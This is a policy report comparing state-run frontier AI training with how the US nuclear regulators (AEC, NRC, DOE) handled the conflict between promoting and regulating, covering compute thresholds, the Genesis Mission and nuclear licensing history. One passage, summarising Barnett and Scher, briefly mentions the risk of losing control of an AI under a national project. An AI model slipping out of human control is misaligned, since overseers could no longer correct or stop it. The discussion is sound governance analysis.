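# Governments regulating their own frontier AI development: lessons from the US Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

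## What state-run AI training is and what self-regulation means

State-run AI training means training an AI model under a government's direction, either with the government's own staff or through a contractor that runs a government-owned laboratory. Private companies still build nearly all frontier models, the models at or near the most capable of their time, so most proposals for AI safety rules are designed for a public regulator overseeing a private company. A government that trains its own model is both developer and regulator, and the officials who want the project to succeed may also decide whether it is safe.

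The United States has faced this problem in nuclear energy for half a century. A 1974 law gave civilian reactors an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but left the government largely to regulate its own nuclear sites. Those sites now belong to the Department of Energy (DOE), which also leads the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. DOE's role in both fields makes the comparison closer than most analogies between AI and nuclear weapons. If the federal government ever trains a frontier model, DOE is a likely place to do it, and the department has decades of experience regulating itself.

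### Training compute and the two legal thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The usual estimate, which *UberWeb* (2026) applies to a range of open models, is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so N counts only these active parameters. Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

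Lawmakers like to set thresholds by training compute because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets it ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Developers that cross a threshold take on safety duties, broadly to assess the model for severe risks, set out precautions and report serious incidents. Neither law bans models above its threshold or requires a licence for them. Developers that stay below a threshold avoid its duties. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, describes a small Italian model whose developers multiplied the hours their chips ran by the chips' measured speed, got 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and concluded that the European rules on systemic risk did not apply to them.

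The largest training runs are now well above both thresholds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

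### Four arrangements

A government can train a model with its own staff, and Switzerland comes closest to doing this. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, develop a language model called Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. CSCS (2026) announced the latest version, Apertus 1.5, in July.

At most American national laboratories, by contrast, the government owns the site and equipment, while a university or company runs the laboratory under contract and employs the scientists. AI funding already goes to laboratories run this way. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported $320 million in DOE awards for AI projects, largely at national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago to work on AI models.

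Governments also let outsiders train models on state-owned computers. In 2022 a research collaboration led by the company Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on a French public supercomputer. The state has less control in this arrangement. It supplies the hardware and can set conditions on its use, but the outsiders make the technical decisions.

DOE's newest project doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. In August 2026 the department launched an initiative to produce open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for science (Department of Energy, 2026). The first is Genesis-Science-1. According to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company itself secured the computing power and handles the training, while DOE scientists choose the problems, supply data and judge whether the results hold up. The government is therefore the sponsor, a supplier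 and the main evaluator of a model it does not train.

The last arrangement is a takeover, where the government centralises the work of private laboratories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a version called the US National Project, in which the government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. Nothing like it exists. Oversight would matter most under this arrangement, because the state would be the only developer at the frontier.

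### Self-regulation, external regulation and advice

A promoter-regulator conflict arises when one body must both promote an activity and regulate it. The textbook case is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted American nuclear power and also licensed the reactors until a 1974 law abolished it. The conflict matters even when everyone involved is careful and honest, because a safety objection that delays a project counts against the managers who have to rule on it.

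Self-regulation here means that a government body sets and enforces the safety rules for its own facilities, as DOE does at its nuclear laboratories. Elsewhere, the term often refers to an industry writing its own voluntary code. DOE's rules are detailed and bind its contractors, but no outsider has the power to overrule the department.

External regulation consists of binding rules that a body outside the operating department enforces. For example, a utility needs a licence from the NRC to run a commercial power reactor, and the NRC can refuse to grant one.

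Advisory oversight falls between the two. An outside body inspects, reports and recommends, but cannot order or forbid anything. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a small independent federal agency, does this for the nuclear weapons complex. If it finds a building unsafe, it can tell the Secretary of Energy but cannot close the building itself.

A department is regulating itself if no outside body has the power to stop its work. It could invite the best AI evaluators in the country to examine its model and still be regulating itself if it were free to ignore them.

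By that test, DOE's AI work so far is self-regulation. According to a Department of Energy fact sheet, the Genesis Mission's models team, which has experts from all 17 national laboratories, is responsible both for developing a library of models and for creating the tools and benchmarks that test each model's safety. For Genesis-Science-1, Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* leaves controls to whoever uses the model: the institution responsible for the work "must still design and enforce those controls."

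The planned controls are sensible. The model will run its tools in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and the system will log its prompts, code changes and conclusions. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication or the use of resources, and the model will not have blanket access to DOE systems. These controls may well be enough for a scientific assistant some distance behind the frontier. But Arcee's announcement mentions no outside body that could delay the release, and an institution that writes its own controls can also relax them when a deadline approaches.

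### Where state training stands in December 2026

Private companies make the strongest models, and the American government's largest civilian AI programme depends heavily on those companies. President Trump launched the programme, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025 to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), a fact sheet for the first anniversary, lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions, a new supercomputer called Lux, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources from industry partners.

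Most of that $2.5 billion is in kind. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, $500 million from its rival AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google also contributed. Another firm, Reflection AI, is to provide open models at the national laboratories, according to *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (Axios, 2026). The Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science, and building models is one of its many activities.

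The Genesis Mission also has a chief whose job is to make it succeed. Darío Gil directs the mission and is also DOE's Under Secretary for Science, responsible for the rest of the department's research. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) asked about reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis, which Gil disputed. The dispute shows how much one office already has at stake in the mission, though it concerns money rather than safety.

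Companies built all 33 of the publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI identified, and no government laboratory in any country appears on the list. Epoch AI searched company releases, leaderboards and download sites up to about mid-2025. The search is now about a year and a half old, and it would not have found a classified training run.

Switzerland has come near the lower threshold. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training the project's 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds of the European figure, over about six million chip-hours. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) records another 1.5 million chip-hours of continued training for the 70-billion-parameter version. If those hours were as productive as the earlier ones, they added about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to roughly 8.4 × 10^24. One more round of that size would put a public model over the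 threshold, but with only about a fiftieth of the compute used in Grok 4's run. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the CSCS announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

The only state-owned entry on Epoch AI's list is Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI marks the figure as low-precision, and reports of the model's size differ. Offshore Technology reported at the launch in March 2024 that Metabrain had 250 billion parameters and seven trillion "data points", which Middle East AI News (2025) gives as tokens. With those numbers, the 6 × N × D formula gives 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. But an Aramco executive told Oil Review Middle East that the version of Metabrain used in the business has 70 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on the same data would take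 only about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Aramco was also developing a version with a trillion parameters in early 2025. In Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula.

China's entries on the list all come from companies: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and two GLM models from Zhipu, with estimated training compute from 1.1 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training is state-run when officials direct it. Zhipu has taken investment from city-government funds, which makes "state-backed" an ambiguous label, but a shareholding does not show that officials direct the company's training.

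Training Genesis-Science-1 may take less compute than its "trillion-parameter-class" size suggests. If Arcee keeps the proportions of Trinity Large, with about 3 percent of the parameters active, and again uses 17 trillion tokens, the run would take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the lower threshold of 10^25. Reaching that threshold would take around 50 trillion tokens. The real design may differ, but a government-sponsored model can have a trillion parameters and still fall outside laws that apply only above a compute threshold.

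Based on public evidence, one state-owned company may have slightly exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the Swiss are approaching that level, and no public body is close to 10^26.

### The argument over a government project

People who call for the state to do more want quite different things. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to advanced AI. A few months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) quotes both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks the nuclear framing is misdirecting policy, partly because a nuclear weapon does its harm when a leader orders a launch, whereas an AI model may do its harm after release, when people misuse it.

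The left-wing case starts from distrust of the companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left with "oligarchs". Ackerman cites as evidence a draft bill promoted by Anthropic, saying that under it regulators would block a model only if the model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a less sweeping measure, a 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies.

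In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, or outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. Trump administration officials had reportedly begun to discuss the soft forms with OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer argues that both kinds of nationalisation would replace competition with political decisions and leave officials to choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support. Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026), attacks the equity stakes as hypocrisy from Republicans who had spent years calling Democrats socialists.

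Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, object to a national project on safety grounds. They grant that it could impose safeguards centrally and keep dangerous models from spreading, and they rate its risk of misuse as low. But they rate the risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and losing control of the AI as high. They prefer building the means for an international halt.

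These disputes are mostly about who should own AI, and settling that would not decide who should regulate it. A full takeover would put the government in the AEC's position of both building the technology and regulating it, unless Congress also set up a separate regulator. Even a half stake would create some of the same conflict, since the government would profit from companies whose models it might need to stop.

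## The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs and the 1974 split

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the country's nuclear programme a government monopoly run by the AEC, a civilian commission of five members. Private companies could not use atomic energy commercially. The AEC wrote safety rules for its own operations and included them in its agreements with contractors, much as DOE does today. Noakes, in *Regulation and NRC Licensing of DOE Privatization Activities*, concludes that the Act in effect made the AEC its own regulator.

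Congress opened civilian nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The NRC's official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010), attributes this mainly to fear that the Soviet Union or Britain would get ahead in the field. Congress told the AEC to encourage companies to build reactors and to protect the public from those reactors, while it continued to make nuclear weapons. The exemption for the government's own sites also dates from this Act, twenty years before the NRC was created. Companies needed a licence, but the AEC's own contractors did not as long as they worked "under contract with and for the account of the Commission" (the Act, quoted in Noakes).

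Under the 1954 arrangement, the Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted the nuclear industry. In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic nevertheless hold up that arrangement's centralised federal regulation as a model for AI policy that encourages commercial development.

### How a reactor got its licence

A utility needed a construction permit from the AEC and, once it had built the plant, an operating licence. It first submitted a safety analysis that covered the site, the construction specifications, the operating plan and the safety features. Nobody had enough experience to write general standards for every kind of reactor, so the AEC judged each application separately.

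The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed the application first. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time outside experts, then did its own review. Both sent recommendations to the commissioners, who made the decision. The commissioners later delegated the decision to licensing boards but could still review any board ruling.

The AEC could grant a construction permit with only "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk, and leave unanswered safety questions until the operating licence. By then the utility had spent its money on the plant, which made a refusal far more painful for everyone.

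The commissioners who made the final decision on reactor permits also funded reactor development. In January 1955 they launched a programme that offered companies research at the national laboratories, subsidies for their own research and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, thought even this was too slow. A 1956 bill that would have required the AEC to build six pilot plants itself narrowly failed. Commissioners who refused a permit could therefore delay the AEC's own programme when Congress already wanted faster results.

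### The Fermi 1 permit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more plutonium than it consumes, on Lake Erie. The site was within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The application, for the plant later named Fermi 1, was the first under the AEC's new programme. The ACRS told the commissioners in an internal report that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there "without public hazard". It also doubted that the company could settle the open questions on schedule.

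The report became known by accident. That June, while AEC staff were still reviewing the permit, the agency's chairman, Lewis Strauss, mentioned to Congress during a defence of the programme's budget that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed what the ACRS had concluded. The AEC then gave no copy of the report to the governor of Michigan and offered one to the Joint Committee only if the committee kept it confidential, which the committee refused to do.

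The regulatory staff were more optimistic than the ACRS, because the company had promised to run tests. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one for a permit, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, one of the three, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

Part of Fermi 1's fuel did melt in October 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, though the accident caused no known harm to the public. The accident doesn't prove the ACRS right, since it had asked for more data and had not predicted a failure. Vance's remark is better evidence of the conflict, because a commissioner with no programme to protect would have had much less reason to count delay as a drawback.

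Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, had his staff study whether to split the AEC. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead made the ACRS a statutory body, required a public hearing on every reactor and ordered the ACRS to publish its reports on licence applications, which the AEC had previously been able to withhold. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which provided $500 million of government accident insurance for each reactor. The AEC could still overrule the ACRS's advice.

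### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors faster than the AEC could review them. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and their caseload by about 600 percent. In January 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act began requiring federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions.

The AEC read the new law narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, and to have its licensing boards consider the environment only when someone at a hearing raised the subject. It also put off any such review until March 1971. Environmentalists sued the AEC over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay, and won. In the D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright held that the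 AEC itself had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental harm, and could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for others to argue the point.

Walker and Wellock list several motives for the AEC's conduct. The agency believed that nuclear plants were cleaner than coal plants, and its staff were overworked, but above all it feared delays in licensing. An overworked agency with no promotional role might have done the same, so Calvert Cliffs is weaker evidence than Fermi 1 of a conflict between the AEC's two jobs.

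When members of Congress proposed giving the AEC the power to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants discharge into rivers, the AEC opposed their bills unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions. It worried that nuclear power would become less competitive, which is not normally a safety regulator's concern.

James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, decided with his colleagues not to appeal. In October 1971 he told a nuclear industry audience to stop expecting the AEC to fight the industry's battles, and described the agency as "a referee serving the public interest".

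### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. The AEC had long treated the containment building, the heavy structure around the reactor, as the last barrier if emergency cooling failed. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a molten core could break through the containment. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had barely tested.

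The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho for this purpose since the early 1960s, but weak management, a design change and lack of money kept delaying it. Money was short partly because the AEC moved funds from the Idaho project and other safety research on existing reactors to the fast breeder, over the objections of both the ACRS and the regulatory staff.

The AEC's regulators could object but had no control over the money. The office that ran reactor safety research was on the agency's management side, and most of the research took place in the AEC's own facilities, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). The regulators therefore depended on the promotional side for the evidence they needed to judge its reactors. In 1969 the AEC had $9 million for regulation, only 3.8 percent of its combined budget for regulating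 and developing civilian reactors. By 1974 the share had risen to 14 percent, but the committee still called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished".

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests with an electrically heated model core. When they let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water, steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break. The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the layout was very different. The tests couldn't show that real emergency systems would fail, but they cast doubt on the calculations the AEC had relied on to show that those systems would work.

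The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor, and utilities were pressing for faster licences. In June 1971 the AEC published interim requirements for emergency cooling. It had decided on them before its task force finished studying the problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a new campaign group, attacked the requirements as vague, and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories had similar doubts.

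Public hearings opened in early 1972 and ran for 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. They exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts and led to a final rule with what Walker and Wellock call small but important revisions. This is the clearest of the three cases because the promotional side had diverted money from the research and had a reason to play down the results.

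The AEC was a real regulator, though. It often imposed requirements the industry opposed, and in June 1971 it proposed cutting the limit on radioactive releases from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100.

### What the 1974 Act moved and what it left

Critics of nuclear power wanted to split the AEC because of its conflict of interest. After the 1973 Arab oil embargo, Nixon wanted to split it so that one agency could concentrate on licensing and, presumably, do it faster. His administration's bill would have given the regulators their own commission but left them dependent on outside contractors or the staff of the agency promoting nuclear power for safety research. The Senate committee insisted that the new regulator have its own research office, and the final Act provided one.

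President Ford signed the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974) on 11 October 1974, and both successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The act gave the NRC all the AEC's "licensing and related regulatory functions". The president appoints the NRC's five commissioners for five-year terms, subject to Senate approval, and chooses the chairman. No more than three commissioners may belong to one party, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a protection that has weakened since 2025. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* argues that the NRC was never fully independent of the rest of the government, and the appointment rules alone support that.

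The rest of the AEC's work went to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which became part of DOE in 1977. ERDA took over the laboratories, the weapons plants and the divisions responsible for military applications and naval reactors. The Senate committee expected it to inherit AEC programmes worth $3.8 billion a year, with about 6,000 federal staff and 85,000 contractor employees. The new regulator would have about 1,900 staff and an operating budget of $125 million.

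Section 202 of the Act lists the government facilities that the NRC does license:

- demonstration fast breeder reactors that supply a utility's grid or serve to show that the design is commercially suitable;
- other demonstration reactors with the same uses, except those that already existed when the Act took effect;
- stores mainly for high-level radioactive waste from licensed activities, such as commercial power plants;
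- facilities that Congress or the government has expressly authorised for long-term storage of the department's own high-level waste, unless they are part of research and development;
- plants that make mixed plutonium-uranium fuel for commercial reactors under a DOE contract, an item Congress added in 1998.

Noakes points out that the facilities on the original list did not yet exist. The NRC so gained authority over future projects, while ERDA, which promoted nuclear energy, kept every reactor, laboratory and weapons plant the government was already running. Another clause kept ERDA responsible for operating its own facilities safely. The NRC's *Governing Legislation* still describes defence nuclear facilities as outside the agency's regulatory work.

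The Senate committee explained the items on the list by saying it wanted the NRC to license government projects that would lead to commercial use, so that the regulator could learn about new designs early and license the commercial versions faster. That reason did not apply to research reactors with no commercial purpose.

The committee's priority for the weapons programme was continuity. ERDA would do the work under the same security conditions as the AEC "and in much the same manner". A one-year study would consider moving the programme to the Defense Department, which would still have left it without an outside regulator. An assistant administrator inside ERDA would oversee environmental protection and safety and report to the agency's head.

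Recent experience gave some reason to doubt that internal checks would be enough. In 1970 the AEC announced plans for a permanent nuclear waste store in an old salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, without thorough studies of the geology or groundwater. Kansas's state geologist and other scientists outside the AEC challenged the choice, and by 1972 they had turned out to be right.

### Whether separation made reactors safer

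In March 1975, soon after the NRC began work, a technician looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. The plant belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that needs NRC licences just as private utilities do, so government ownership alone did not exempt a reactor from NRC regulation.

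Four years later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling worked as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building stayed intact, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor.

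President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. The Kemeny Commission's October 1979 report harshly criticized the NRC. It found that the agency was so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it had not paid enough attention to overall safety, and it saw traces of the AEC's promotional outlook in how the NRC regulated. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the NRC's five-member structure and strengthened the chairman's powers instead.

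The 1974 Act can fairly be defended on the grounds that the NRC was only four years old and had inherited most of its people and rules from the AEC. But that also means Congress couldn't change an agency's habits simply by moving its staff. The conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power was not the only problem. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, and neither the NRC nor the industry had put the information together, which can happen even when an agency has no wish to promote the industry it regulates.

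In response to the accident, the NRC tightened the training and licensing of operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site and set up an office to study problems at working reactors. These reforms make it hard to credit any later improvement in safety to the 1974 split alone. The industry was also gaining experience, and no American commercial reactors stayed under the AEC for comparison.

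The evidence is better on how the regulator treated unwelcome findings. In 1972 the AEC commissioned a large study of accident risks, which concluded in 1975 that nuclear power was very safe compared with other hazards. Critics objected that the data did not support the comparisons in the study's summary. In January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. The NRC, which had no reactor programme of its own, publicly backed away from a reassuring conclusion, whereas the AEC had tried to hide awkward test results while it was promoting a breeder reactor.

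### The charge that the NRC became too cautious

Other critics think the separation went too far. An NRC official can be blamed for an accident but gets little credit for a plant that runs well, so asking for one more study is usually the safe choice for them. Utilities and their customers pay for the delay. In Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without properly considering the harm of forgoing nuclear power. He also noted that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

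That number is weaker evidence about the NRC than it seems, because American utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, so for many years the NRC had few new plants to authorise. The NRC suspended operating licences after the accident, but it issued the next full-power licence in August 1980 and approved more than 40 other reactors over the following nine years. In one of the most bitter cases, the Shoreham plant on Long Island, the main obstacle was New York State, which refused to take part in emergency planning.

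Complaints about slow licensing began before the NRC existed. One utility executive of the time called the AEC's process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". The average review of a construction permit went from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, even though the AEC was also promoting nuclear power.

The NRC has sometimes been too lenient as well, even though it has no duty to promote the nuclear industry. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio put off a safety inspection for several weeks. When workers inspected the plant in early 2002, they found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

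Still, the charge is partly right, and Congress accepted as much in 2024 when it passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to make its reviews "efficient, timely, and predictable". In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026), a report for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find that recent reforms have improved efficiency. They would go further by cutting or abolishing application fees, simplifying environmental reviews and ending mandatory hearings.

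Those last two proposals would loosen safeguards that grew out of the AEC's failures. Congress made hearings mandatory after Fermi 1, and the court in Calvert Cliffs forced the AEC to take environmental reviews seriously. These safeguards don't have to stay the same, and an uncontested hearing may add little. But Longstreth and colleagues themselves warn that careless changes could damage public confidence in the NRC, and the AEC had lost the public's confidence by 1974.

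## How the Department of Energy regulates its own nuclear sites

DOE's safety system looks a lot like the licensing process that the NRC inherited from the AEC. A contractor writes a safety analysis, an official reviews it and gives permission, inspectors visit, and violators can face fines. But the reviewer, the inspectors and the people who issue the fines all belong to the department that wants the facility running. *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 205 "high-hazard" facilities under this system, including research reactors and tanks of radioactive waste.

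### From safety analysis to permission

DOE sorts most high-hazard facilities into three categories by how far the effects of an accident could spread. An accident at a Category 1 facility could seriously affect people outside the site. There were only two of these facilities in 2008. The effects of an accident would stay within the site at a Category 2 facility, and within the immediate area at a Category 3 facility.

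A building's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, so a contractor that undercounts the material could face lighter requirements. In *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026), the Department of Energy's enforcement office criticised how the contractor at Los Alamos National Laboratory decided which sealed radioactive sources to leave out of the count.

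Next, the contractor defines the work, identifies natural and man-made hazards, and writes a "documented safety analysis" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Safety basis*). This analysis and the controls based on it, such as a limit on the amount of plutonium in a room, make up the facility's safety basis. A new facility may not start work until DOE approves the safety basis in a written evaluation.

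The approving official usually works for the programme office responsible for the site, which also builds weapons, runs research or cleans up waste. GAO notes that the authorization covers production as well as safety. NRC staff who reviewed DOE's process at a waste treatment plant at Hanford, in Washington State, found some similarities to their own licensing. But DOE was designing and building the plant at the same time, so the plant's safety basis changed more during construction than it normally would for an NRC applicant.

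The last step is a readiness review. The contractor checks that its staff, procedures and equipment match the approved safety basis. A DOE team then repeats the check before a DOE official allows the facility to start.

A facility's design can change after approval. When a contractor wants to change something or discovers a problem, it has to work out whether the existing safety analysis covers it. If not, the contractor needs DOE's approval. DOE can avoid a shutdown by accepting a "justification for continued operation", which allows a temporary departure from the safety basis with extra precautions. Los Alamos used one after finding an unsafe fire door, and removed the nuclear material from the room until it had a new door.

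That is a sensible use, but many of these departures were long-lasting. GAO found that 67 of the 205 facilities had at least one in December 2007, and that the departures were expected to last 930 days on average. One had been in force since March 2003, and DOE officials gave no end date for 27 others.

### Inspections

DOE staff at each site watch the contractor's daily work, but they report to the same programme office that approved the safety basis. A headquarters office that does not answer to the programme offices also inspects sites. This was the Office of Health, Safety and Security in 2008 and has been the Office of Enterprise Assessments since 2014. At defence sites, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) also reviews safety as an outside adviser.

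The independent office's powers depend on the Secretary of Energy. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) pointed out that no law fixed the functions of DOE's internal safety office, so the department could downgrade it. In 1999, DOE removed the office's permanent staff from its sites, saying they duplicated the programme offices' work. In 2006 it replaced the office, and more than 20 nuclear safety reviewers did not move to the successor.

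Staffing is a problem again, at least for security. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reported in October that GAO had found that oversight of nuclear material decreased after staff cuts. The NRC can also lose inspectors to budget cuts, but when DOE cuts inspectors, it both saves money and avoids inspections of its own work.

### Regulations and orders

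DOE's main safety regulations are three parts of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR):

- 10 CFR 830 covers quality assurance and the safety basis.
- 10 CFR 835 protects workers from radiation.
- 10 CFR 851 covers other dangers at work, such as chemicals and machinery.

DOE normally has to publish a proposed change to these regulations and consider public comments before adopting it. According to DOE's *Nuclear and Facility Safety Rules*, regulations bind contractors even if their contracts don't mention them.

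DOE orders are internal directives that bind a contractor only through its contract, and DOE can change them without asking the public. They contain much of the practical detail, including the requirement for a readiness review. DOE rewrote many orders for new reactor projects in 2025.

Public comment sometimes changes DOE's rules. In 2018 DOE proposed wording that could have let it change how it assigns hazard categories by issuing a new technical standard. Commenters objected that this would bypass the public, and DOE dropped the wording from the final rule, *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020). They also objected to DOE's plan to stop approving each facility's annual safety update, but DOE went ahead, arguing that it already approved significant changes as they came up.

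DOE can also waive its own regulations. In December 2025, its nuclear energy office asked for a waiver from parts of 10 CFR 851 for companies building new reactors and fuel plants. The waiver would make the same changes as an amendment that DOE was still drafting. DOE's *Request for Variance to 10 CFR 851 Requirements* (2025) acknowledged that some people might see this as "circumventing the public comment requirement". An acting under secretary approved the waiver on 5 January 2026, and DOE published the proposed amendment for comment 16 days later.

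Some of the waived requirements were hard to defend. Under one, workers doing fine work with bare hands below 60.8 degrees Fahrenheit, which is ordinary weather at Idaho National Laboratory, needed special hand protection such as warm-air jets. The department's safety office also made the waiver conditional on workplaces staying as safe as before. But another change allows enforcement only after consultation with the local DOE manager or the official who approves the safety basis, either of whom may have a stake in the project.

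A dispute over radiation protection shows how hard it can be to tell what DOE's policy is. The ALARA principle ("as low as reasonably achievable") asks operators to reduce doses below the legal limits where practical. In January 2026, Camacho (2026) reported in *DOE kills radiation safety standard* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had ended its use at DOE. A DOE spokesperson denied this a few days later, on 16 January (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE denies ditching ALARA*, 2026). However, Campbell, Jochim and Noble (2026), in *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*, cite an internal memo announcing the change, and note that the change would not affect the dose limits.

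The NRC also wants to drop ALARA, but it published its plan as a proposed rule and took comments until 31 August 2026 (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026). An independent regulator can reach the same policy as DOE, although the public could see more clearly how the NRC was developing it.

### Fines and fees

The Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that gave reactor owners government accident insurance, also protects DOE's contractors. If a contractor causes a nuclear accident, even through gross negligence, the government pays for the damage. This weakens contractors' financial incentive to be careful.

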